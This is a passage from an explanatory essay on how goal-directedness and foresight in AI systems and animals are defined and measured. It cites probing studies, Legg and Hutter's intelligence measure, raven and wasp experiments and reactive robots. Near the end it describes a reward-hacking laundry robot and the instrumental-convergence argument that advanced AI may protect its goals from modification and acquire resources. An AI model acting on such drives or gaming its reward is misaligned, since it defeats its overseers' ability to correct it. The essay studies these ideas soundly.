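Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The earlier activations were more informative than the later ones for sequences this long. The map was also harder to recover from the later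 activations, perhaps because the model had by then narrowed its focus to the next move.

Unlike the experiments on chess and Sokoban networks, this study did not show that the model uses the information the probes found. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions where they had decoded the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its answer.

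### Whether there is anything objective to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its objections concern unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy does equally well, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible pursuit of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 when a system can't affect the outcome, which seems right if the score represents evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such problems are fairly easy to fix.

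They consider it much harder to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate some of these possibilities, for example by replacing the cheese with other food, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. For many purposes these distinctions don't matter. To find out whether a courier robot will leave a parcel behind when the fire alarm sounds, a building manager doesn't need to know whether the robot wants to deliver the parcel or to have delivered it.

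Other agents complicate the measurement too. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. A measure that treats the second mouse as part of the environment rather than as an agent could be badly wrong about the first. Methods exist for analysing such situations, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

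Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system may not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against studies like that of Arghal and colleagues, who probed the activations of a single network while it worked on a task. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice that may be more important. The mice's brain activity tracked progress through a task without representing a specific goal, so a probe that looks for the goal itself could find nothing in an animal that reliably reaches it.

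Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that Dennett's account is a poor foundation for an objective measure, because it allows several descriptions of the same system to be equally valid if they all predict its behaviour. A score then describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they already present their score as evidence relative to a chosen set of outcomes. Once researchers fix those outcomes, they can still check whether the inferred goal predicts what the system does next. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

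### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A goal that predicts behaviour in familiar situations may fail to do so in new ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict about an AI from its past behaviour alone. They made generous assumptions: that the AI always chooses what it expects to be best, that the observer can see the outcome it is trying to achieve, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed.

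In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover. The AI is now going to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues constructed two world models that agree about everything the observer has seen but disagree about these new patients:

| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
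|---|---|---|
| Current patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

With either model, the AI would give B to its current patients. For the new patients, it would choose B with the first model and A with the second. The observer knows the AI's goal and has seen all its decisions, but still can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients. The models can differ because they contain different assumptions about how patients would have responded if their blood pressure had been different, which the existing records don't show.

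Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the AI's expected advantage from choosing B over A must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without observations it could be from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out a treatment only when the whole range is on one side of zero. If the observer knows that part of the environment has changed but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also proved that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, if fairness means that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different group.

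The range gets wider if the AI may have learned a slightly different goal. Suppose that when a patient recovers, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the AI also counts the result as good. B's advantage could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, the range is again −1 to 1.

An observer can narrow the range by watching the AI in several environments, especially if some include part of the expected change. Data from the new setting can also help, although in one example, knowing how common each blood-pressure level was among older patients still didn't rule out either treatment. Knowing what causes what can narrow the range further. An experimenter who can give an agent new goals may learn more than one who only watches, as in Richens and colleagues' theorem about recovering an agent's world model. But that theorem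 assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its environment, and in the medical example, the two models disagree because of unrecorded differences between patients.

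## Why definitions of intelligence mention goals

Psychologists linked goals with intelligence long before AI research began. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card instead of going round its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way across. He keeps the same goal and changes his path to suit the obstacles, while the filings follow a fixed path and chance determines whether it reaches the magnet.

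James concluded that "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment" are the mark of mentality. He was defining the subject matter of psychology rather than intelligence, but he added that people use this test to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one.

By this test, the courier that follows the beacon and stays pressed against a wall behaves like the filings, while the one that takes the detour behaves like Romeo. But James didn't require anyone to plan the detour in advance. In another of his examples, a frog swimming up for air meets an upturned jar and explores restlessly until it finds the way out. Trial and error would pass the test, as long as the animal keeps the same goal while trying different ways to reach it.

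James didn't think a useful result was enough either, since digestion and plant growth are useful too, and most people attribute them to automatic mechanism. He described physiologists who tested for purpose by altering an animal's body. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some physiologists took this as a sign of purpose. James left open whether they were right, but their procedure resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of changing the effects of a system's actions.

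### Seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some 70 definitions from reference works, psychologists and AI researchers. Several are close to James's criterion. The psychologist J. P. Das defined intelligence as the ability to plan and structure one's behaviour "with an end in view". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Newell and Simon, who built subgoals into the General Problem Solver, wrote of behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapted to the demands of its environment.

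The engineer James Albus gave the definition most relevant to planning over time. He called intelligence the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. An appropriate action is one that makes success more likely, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. A courier that interrupts its job to fetch a key fits this description well.

Many of the other definitions don't mention goals. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, V. A. C. Henmon as knowledge and the capacity for it, and Edwin Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that intelligence means getting better over time. Ten of the 18 definitions from AI researchers explicitly mention goals or ends, including Legg and Hutter's own. About five of the 35 from psychologists do, and none of the 18 from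 dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts.

Legg and Hutter nevertheless concluded that most of the definitions share a common core: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They relied partly on interpretation, taking definitions that mention success or profiting from experience to imply some objective. That reading is reasonable, but it means the definitions agree about goals less explicitly than the summary suggests.

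### Legg and Hutter's measure

In a longer paper, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and the other parts are:

- π, the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far;
- μ (mu), an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could describe, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1;
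- V(π, μ), the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- K(μ), the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The agent learns its goal from the rewards, much as a dog learns from treats what its trainer wants. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that try simple explanations first, because an agent has to work out from experience which environment it is in. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

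Suppose there were only two environments. One takes 3 bits to describe and pays 1 for pressing a button, so its weight is 1/8. The other is the courier's original corridor, with the rewards scaled down to 0.2 on the left and 1 on the right. Suppose it takes 5 bits, for a weight of 1/32. (Real environments would take far longer programs.)

| Agent | Reward for the button | Reward in the corridor | Score |
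|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.131 |
| Far-sighted | 1 | 1 | 0.156 |
| Corridor specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |

The greedy agent's score is 1 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.131. The far-sighted agent scores about 19 per cent higher. The specialist is perfect in the corridor but gets the lowest overall score because it fails in the simpler environment. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, very low, since it could only play chess.

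The formula has no discount factor, because any fixed factor limits an agent's effective horizon, and some tasks would need a longer one. Legg and Hutter considered a discount under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, but chose instead to limit each environment's total reward to 1. A reward after a million steps can therefore count as much as one on the first step.

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to illustrate why looking ahead helps. At each step, an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it always slides down on the next step and gets a larger reward. All rewards halve with each step. At the start, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047, while climbing and sliding earns 1/4. An agent that maximises its next reward will rest, except when it acts at random, while one that maximises the sum of its next two rewards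 will climb. Legg and Hutter argue that the second agent will also generally score higher across environments.

Looking ahead does not in itself raise an agent's score on this measure. An agent that had learned by trial and error that climbing leads to a reward would do just as well on the slide. The score also doesn't depend on how much computation the agent uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build, has the highest possible score. It takes into account every computable environment and every possible future before each action.

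Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated scores by generating random programs in a very simple programming language, running agents in the resulting environments and averaging their rewards. The results depend on the language. In one designed for handling lists, for example, environments built from lists have short programs and so count for more. According to Legg and Veness, the choice of language matters little for extremely powerful agents that can practise beforehand, but it does matter for more limited ones.

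### From action to foresight

These definitions suggest an argument for treating the pursuit of distant goals as a mark of intelligence:

1. Intelligence shows in action.
2. An observer can judge an action only against an end.
3. To reach ends in varied conditions, a system has to fit its present choices to later results.
4. Fitting present choices to later results is therefore a mark of intelligence.

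One objection to the claim that intelligence shows in action is that someone can understand a thing without acting on it. A chess master silently watching a game may understand the position better than either player. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without any objective could be intelligent in an abstract sense, but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This is a good reason to look for intelligence in action. It doesn't show that intelligence consists of action, but it doesn't need to for action to be a mark of intelligence. The chess master could also reveal their understanding by answering questions, which is itself an action.

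### Block's lookup table

The opposite problem is a system that acts intelligently without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used *psychologism* for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

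His example is a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person throughout the conversation, even though it only finds entries in a list.

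Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it works in a wide range of environments. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that the flaw is in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, the example doesn't show that internal processes matter.

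The machine would also be too large to build, though this doesn't affect Block's point about what is possible in principle. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a table covering ten turns would need 10³⁰ different final replies. Nobody could write or store that many, so a real system that handles so many situations must do it without storing a separate reply for each one.

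Smaller tables are a practical concern, however. Legg and Hutter note that a program made of special routines for common IQ questions could score respectably and be almost useless for anything else. Good results are therefore better evidence of intelligence when the system couldn't have prepared for the specific situations in the test.

In Block's example, whoever wrote the table had to work out which replies made sense. Similarly, Stockfish's searches supplied much of the foresight in the chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues. In both cases, the results show that some process fitted actions to later outcomes, but not that the system does this itself when it acts.

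### Whose end, and where it came from

An observer can easily judge an action against the wrong goal. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of a person and an AI system playing a puzzle game. The system may have been built only to score points, while the person gives up some points to enjoy the game more. Their scores would then be a poor way to compare their intelligence.

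Even when an agent has the right goal, its success doesn't always reflect its intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, and each "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have settled on "yes", but this time the stranger shoots anyone who gives that answer. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and survive. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows. Averaging success over many environments helps measure intelligence because an agent that relies on luck in one environment will usually do badly in others.

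Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that judging an agent against a given goal leaves out how it came to have that goal. In their view, general intelligence starts with forming or identifying problems, well before solving them. They argue that defining intelligence by a universal goal that included all others would not fix this omission, because any action that served one part of the goal would work against another. They propose studying intelligence as a process of making sense of the world, from which agents and their goals gradually emerge.

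Part of this process fits the usual definitions. A scientist who picks a promising question often does so as a subgoal of a larger aim, such as curing a disease. But this doesn't explain where the larger aim came from, and a measure that takes its goals from the environment's rewards can't explain it either. The objection shows that definitions based on goals are incomplete, though success at reaching goals may still be good evidence of intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves describe their alternative as a concept that "can never be spoken of clearly", which makes it hard to use for comparing systems.

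### Whether varied success needs foresight

The third step of the argument says that reaching goals in varied conditions requires choosing actions for their later results. This is too strong as it stands, since a thermostat keeps a room warm in varied weather by correcting errors in temperature as they arise. Chen makes a similar objection to defining intelligence as adaptation. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing temperatures and high pressures, and some viruses can infect several species, but few people would call either intelligent.

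The claim is more convincing when reaching the goal requires a sacrifice first, as with the locked door or the playground slide. In these cases, a system has to predict the later result or have learned values or habits that already reflect it. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models supports a version of this claim, although it doesn't show that an agent plans.

Chen argues that definitions based on reward have trouble accounting for foresight. In the marshmallow experiment, children can have a treat now or wait and get more. An observer who counts rewards at every step will give a higher rating to the child who takes the treat right away. An observer who counts only at the end can't tell whether a child who waited foresaw the larger reward or just got lucky.

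Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the first problem by adding up rewards over the agent's whole life. Repeated tests largely solve the second, since an agent that tossed a coin would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of making the better choice in all of ten different tests. But repetition can't distinguish foresight from a learned rule such as "always wait". To do that, the tests must include cases where waiting is a mistake, and the agent must have some way of recognising them.

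Reaching many different goals is therefore good evidence of intelligence when a system couldn't have prepared for the conditions and has to accept short-term losses along the way. Pursuing a single distant goal by a fixed route is much weaker evidence.

### Efficiency in learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose two couriers can each handle ten buildings perfectly, but one practised for five days in each building and the other for 5,000. On Chollet's view, the first is more intelligent. Woodrow's older definition in the 2007 collection, "the capacity to acquire capacity", expresses a similar idea.

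Legg and Hutter agree that speed of learning matters. They write that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that solving it eventually may take nothing more than a long series of guesses. Their measure partly reflects learning speed, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in environments that give them early. But it doesn't penalize the agent for practice before the test or for the amount of computation it uses.

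Chen raises several objections to defining intelligence this way. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, which would mean that intelligence declines with age. AI systems can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of items, so they would far outrank humans. If one student learns quickly until reaching 90 per cent and then slows down, while another starts slowly and finishes faster, it isn't clear which is the more efficient learner.

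The last of these is a problem for anyone who wants a single number. The other two depend on which skills the tester chooses, and memorising a list is a poor test of learning something new. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, which is an odd reading because efficiency matters most when these are scarce.

Chollet's proposal keeps goals in the definition. A skill is an ability to do something well, so a tester still needs to know what counts as success. Under his proposal, the tester also asks how much experience the system needed to acquire the skill.

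### Prediction and benefit

Intelligence still has no agreed definition. Chen cites a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers in which 56 per cent supported Pei Wang's definition, the most popular of nine. It describes intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, and doesn't mention goals.

Chen compares six kinds of definition by their match with ordinary usage, exactness, simplicity and usefulness to science, then proposes defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". This makes foresight part of intelligence, whereas in Legg and Hutter's measure it is only one way to get good results. The definition requires both prediction and benefit because a weather-forecasting system predicts well but few people call it intelligent, and benefit can come from luck. In one example,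 two people foresee a good olive harvest. One waits for cheaper oil, while the other reserves olive presses and makes a fortune by renting them out. The second person counts as more intelligent because they benefit more from the same prediction.

Researchers could use the definition to test a laundry robot. They could measure its predictions by asking it when to hang the clothes outside and when to bring them in, then measure how well it used those predictions by checking how wet the clothes were at the end. But the definition still involves goals, because what counts as a "benefit" depends on what the system, or whoever it works for, values.

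Chen also claims that current commercial AI agents can't count as intelligent, partly because they only react to inputs and don't update their predictions. That is hard to reconcile with language-model agents that test their work, find a mistake and revise their plans. Most of these agents start work only when someone gives them a task, but so do many human employees.

### Intelligence and good ends

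If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, an agent can be intelligent whether or not its goals are good. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal is whatever the environment rewards. A courier that learns quickly and plans well could use the same abilities to deliver parcels or to hide them, and would be equally intelligent in either case.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this independence the *orthogonality thesis*. The thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One exception is that a very simple system couldn't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are, so it could still be true even though developers might tend to produce systems with goals they approve of, or training might favour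 some goals over others. It does imply that nobody can infer from a system's intelligence alone that its goals are good.

Some people use "intelligence" more broadly, to include good judgement about what is worth pursuing. Chen relies on something like this usage when discussing a robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes, so it dirties clean ones to wash them again. Chen says the robot doesn't fit the ordinary idea of intelligence because it ignores everything except its reward. On Legg and Hutter's conception, the robot may be highly intelligent, and the fault lies in its goal. The disagreement is partly about words. Someone who reserves "intelligence" for systems with sensible aims still needs another term for the robot's skill at earning rewards, and that skill could increase without its aims improving.

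## Whether looking ahead is good evidence of intelligence

A definition can link intelligence with distant goals even if the two don't go together in practice. If looking ahead is good evidence of intelligence, people who do more of it should usually score higher on other measures of intelligence. It should also be hard to get the same behaviour from an animal or a machine that has no foresight.

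### Patience and test scores

Psychologists measure how steeply people discount the future by offering them choices such as £50 today or £100 in a year. Someone who finds the two equally attractive has a discount factor of 0.5 per year. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined the results of 24 studies and found that people with higher intelligence scores tended to discount less steeply. The average correlation was real but weak, at −0.23. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the more patient one about 57 per cent of the time.

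The correlation doesn't show why the two go together. Comparing amounts and delays may be easier for people who can hold more in mind. Money could also matter, since someone whose rent is due tomorrow has a good reason to take the £50. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues, in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, looked at the role of working memory and described the basis of the relationship as uncertain. The sample of studies was also unusual, since more than half were of children. Only one of the three that didn't involve special groups, such as psychiatric patients, found a significant correlation. Later research has continued to link steep discounting with lower intelligence, although differences in social background may explain some of this.

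Discounting tasks also leave out most of what a planner has to do. Someone who chooses £100 in a year only has to wait for it. A courier robot with a discount factor of 0.99 gives heavy weight to future rewards, but it cannot work out which way to go without information about where the jobs are.

### Planning depth in a board game

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured planning more directly. Participants played a game like noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for players to memorise.

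The researchers inferred how many moves ahead each person was thinking from the moves they chose, because planning depth can't be observed directly. They built a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, then searches ahead along the most promising lines. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. For each player, they found the settings that best predicted that player's moves, and took the length of the program's main line of play as the planning depth. In one test with 40 players, the program predicted 41 per cent of the moves that weren't used to fit it. The squares it considered were also similar to those that players looked at.

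Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. They gained about 90 Elo points (the usual measure of strength in chess), enough to score about 63 per cent against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 people who played the game at home on a mobile app.

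The estimated depths depend on the program's assumptions. The program estimated that players looked four to six moves ahead, which is more than they reported, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. Depth still increased with practice under several versions of the program.

These results support a link between looking ahead and skill. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places this link within a long debate about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or search. The results are much weaker evidence about intelligence, because the players learned to plan further ahead in this game over five sessions, presumably without becoming more intelligent. In another experiment, players given 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than those given 5 but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

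### Ravens that keep a tool

Some birds store food for later, but this could be a specialised instinct. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested whether five captive ravens could plan for these activities.

In the tool version, each raven first learned to get food out of a box with a particular stone. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and the researchers took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they let the raven take one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes later. In the other version, the useful object was a token that the raven could trade with a person for food. Later tests extended the delay to 17 hours or put a smaller, immediate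 food reward on the tray.

| Test | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Used the object after 15 minutes | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| Used the object after 17 hours | 88.8% | 95.8% |
| Chose the object over immediate food, 15-minute delay | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Chose the object over immediate food, almost no delay | 100% | 100% |

The first token figure is the share of chosen tokens that the ravens later exchanged. They chose the token 143 times out of 144. They also took the right object in all eight first trials, which birds choosing at random from four objects would do about once in 65,000 attempts. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan in different areas of life about as well as apes.

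The ravens' choices could have been neither random nor planned. The birds had five training trials with the stone and 35 with the token, all leading to food, so they may have taken these objects because they had come to value them, with no thought of what would happen later. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans kept tokens for later, acknowledged that its own training could have had this effect.

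### The same choices without planning

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested this explanation by putting 500 simulated ravens through the same training and tests. Each bird stores a value for every action it can take towards an object, and a separate value for the object itself. It learns both through what is essentially temporal-difference learning, which moves each value a fifth of the way towards the value of what came next and doesn't discount for delay.

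Suppose the food is worth 6 and all the object values start at 0. The first time the bird uses the stone, the value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second time, the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, because the stone led to the box. With enough practice, the stone's value approaches 6. The small reward on the tray is worth only 2, so the bird takes the stone instead. The bird appears to have self-control, but it never predicts what will happen after the delay.

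The simulated birds matched the main pattern in the ravens' results. They chose the right object well above chance from the start, did worse when the tray also held food, and were nearly perfect when there was almost no delay. When Lind removed the object values and kept only the action values, the birds failed to learn to take the tool and increasingly took the small reward. So associative learning of action values alone can't explain the ravens' behaviour, but associative learning that also includes object values might.

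Kabadayi and Osvath argued that if the birds valued the object for itself, they should find it equally attractive whatever the delay. They concluded from the rise from about 74 to 100 per cent that the birds took time into account. In Lind's simulation, the rise occurs because using the object brings food immediately and on every trial, which strengthens the object's value. The last test also came after many rewarded trials.

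The simulation didn't match the real ravens exactly. Its birds did worse with the stone and were less tempted by immediate food in the token version. Lind also had to guess how much the ravens preferred one food to the other, because the original study hadn't measured it. Lind therefore concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out. Later tests could separate the two explanations better by withholding rewards until the animals have made all their choices, as researchers do in outcome devaluation.

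In her ninth trial, one raven found a way to open the box without the stone, so the researchers left her out of the later tool tests. Her solution may be more informative than the planned tests, because keeping the goal and changing the means is what James looked for. However, she could have discovered the trick by accident.

Training can't explain everything birds do. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird cognition, chicks with no relevant experience can get around a barrier by first moving away from the object they want. But a chick could inherit this ability, in which case natural selection would have produced it, as training produced the ravens' behavior.

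### The wasp and the cricket

A well-known story about the digger wasp *Sphex* is supposed to show how inherited behaviour can look like foresight. The wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket and leaves it with her eggs as food for the young. Before dragging the cricket inside, she leaves it at the entrance and inspects the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, she did this forty times in a row without pulling the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routines that look intelligent.

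*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the routine forty times, but wasps from another colony of the same species began dragging the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and she broke the routine after four, four and seven repeats. In the 1980s, the biologist Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the pattern, and the other nine gave up searching or didn't finish for other reasons.

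The repeated visits may also be useful. Brockmann thought they helped stop prey from getting stuck in the burrow, and wasps of some species go inside to turn round. Other work that Keijzer describes suggests that wasps are more capable. Wasps of one species look after several nests at once, and after inspecting a nest once, they adjust how many caterpillars they bring to it for the rest of the day.

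The test is still a good one. Moving the cricket disrupts one step towards the wasp's goal without changing the goal, so her response can show whether that step is automatic. The mistake was to infer how all wasps behave from one step by some of them, and a single success can mislead in the same way.

### Robots that react

In the 1980s, several AI researchers set out to show how much a machine could do without planning. Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another moved it towards open space, and no part of the robot kept a map or a plan. His laboratory's robot Herbert wandered through offices looking for empty drinks cans to collect.

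Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, took a similar approach in 1987 with Pengi, a program that played the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks and can kick the blocks at the bees that chase it. Pengi used rules to choose each action, without searching through future moves. It kept track of things by their current role, such as "the block I'm about to kick" or "the bee chasing me". It would get behind a block and then kick it at a bee, which could easily look planned.

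Critics replied that reacting works only when a system can see what it needs and somebody has prepared a suitable response. The philosopher David Kirsh pointed to activities such as taking precautions against a danger that is still out of sight. The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg argued that the number of situations needing a response grows exponentially with the number of facts a system must consider. Just 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations. Ginsberg also proposed a block-stacking problem that he thought reactive systems couldn't solve, but Chapman answered with a program that solved it by reacting.

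Chapman's answer shows that a detour doesn't always require look-ahead. In the locked-door corridor, a courier robot could follow the rule "without the key, go left; with the key, go right". It would move away from the job, collect the key and come back without predicting anything. The rule fails if someone moves the key to the right of the start, or if the robot meets an obstacle the programmer never considered. A detour is therefore good evidence of look-ahead only if neither the programmer nor earlier training had already supplied the detour.

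### Why chess didn't settle the question

Chess programs look ahead. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. IBM's Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions per second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but few people concluded that it was generally intelligent.

A sign of intelligence in humans may be much weaker evidence in a machine that acquired it differently. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game with a mind that also handles conversations, journeys and money, so skill at chess is evidence about that mind. Deep Blue's designers gave it the rules, the goal and much of its chess knowledge, and it couldn't use its search for anything else. There was therefore a good reason to change the test, although some AI researchers complain, sometimes fairly,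 that sceptics stop counting any ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Patience may also be weaker evidence in a machine, since a programmer can raise a discount factor from 0.5 to 0.999 by changing one line of code.

Chess also makes looking ahead unusually easy, because the rules fix exactly what each move does and both players can see the whole board. For a robot in an office, predicting the outcomes of possible actions can be harder than choosing between those outcomes. MuZero's results are more impressive in this respect because it had to learn to predict, but it still needed separate training for each game.

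Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess well without search, so strong play isn't reliable evidence of search. Brooks thought that AI had put too much weight on tasks like chess in the first place. Deep Blue could not find its way through a changing landscape as an elephant can, and Brooks argued in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" that perceiving and moving around in the real world were a better foundation for intelligence.

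### Tests that are harder to pass without foresight

A success is stronger evidence of look-ahead when it would be less likely without it. Suppose a system that looks ahead passes a familiar test 90 per cent of the time, while one with well-trained habits passes 80 per cent of the time. A pass then favours look-ahead by only 1.125 to 1. If the test is unfamiliar, and habits work only 10 per cent of the time while look-ahead still works 90 per cent of the time, a pass favours look-ahead by 9 to 1. Three independent passes on unfamiliar tests favour look-ahead by 729 to 1, and it would take about 56 independent passes on familiar tests to match that.

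An experimenter could make a courier robot's test much harder to pass by habit. The robot would learn separately that keys open doors and that parcels can be behind doors, but would never practise the whole sequence. The experimenter would then put it in a new building, with the key in the opposite direction from the door. In some trials the door would already be open, so a robot that always collected keys would waste time. In others, the door would open with a lever instead of a key. Only the first attempt in each building would count, because after that the robot could repeat what had worked.

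Existing tests of language models use parts of this design. Arghal and colleagues removed the door that made the key useful, and Corrêa and colleagues removed the familiar names from their planning problems. Both changes exposed some reliance on habit or wording that the original tests did not detect. Keeping test problems out of a model's training is harder, because the millions of documents used to train it may describe similar puzzles.

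An animal or AI system can fail such a test for reasons other than a lack of foresight. One of the five ravens never took part in the stone test because he was too afraid of the box. Passing shows foresight only in the kind of problem tested. A robot that can find keys in any building might be very bad at planning a week's deliveries.

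## What can go wrong as goals reach further and systems grow more capable

Suppose the courier robot's only task is a job four steps away. It has little use for a bigger battery or a master key, and switching it off afterwards doesn't affect the task. If its task is a year of deliveries, the battery, the key and staying switched on all become useful. They would be equally useful to a robot that waters plants. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same instrumental goals. It underlies the best-known argument that capable systems could do serious harm even if nobody gave them a harmful goal.

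*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012 but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. An action can be useful for many different aims, as filing a tax return is, without anyone having an urge to do it.

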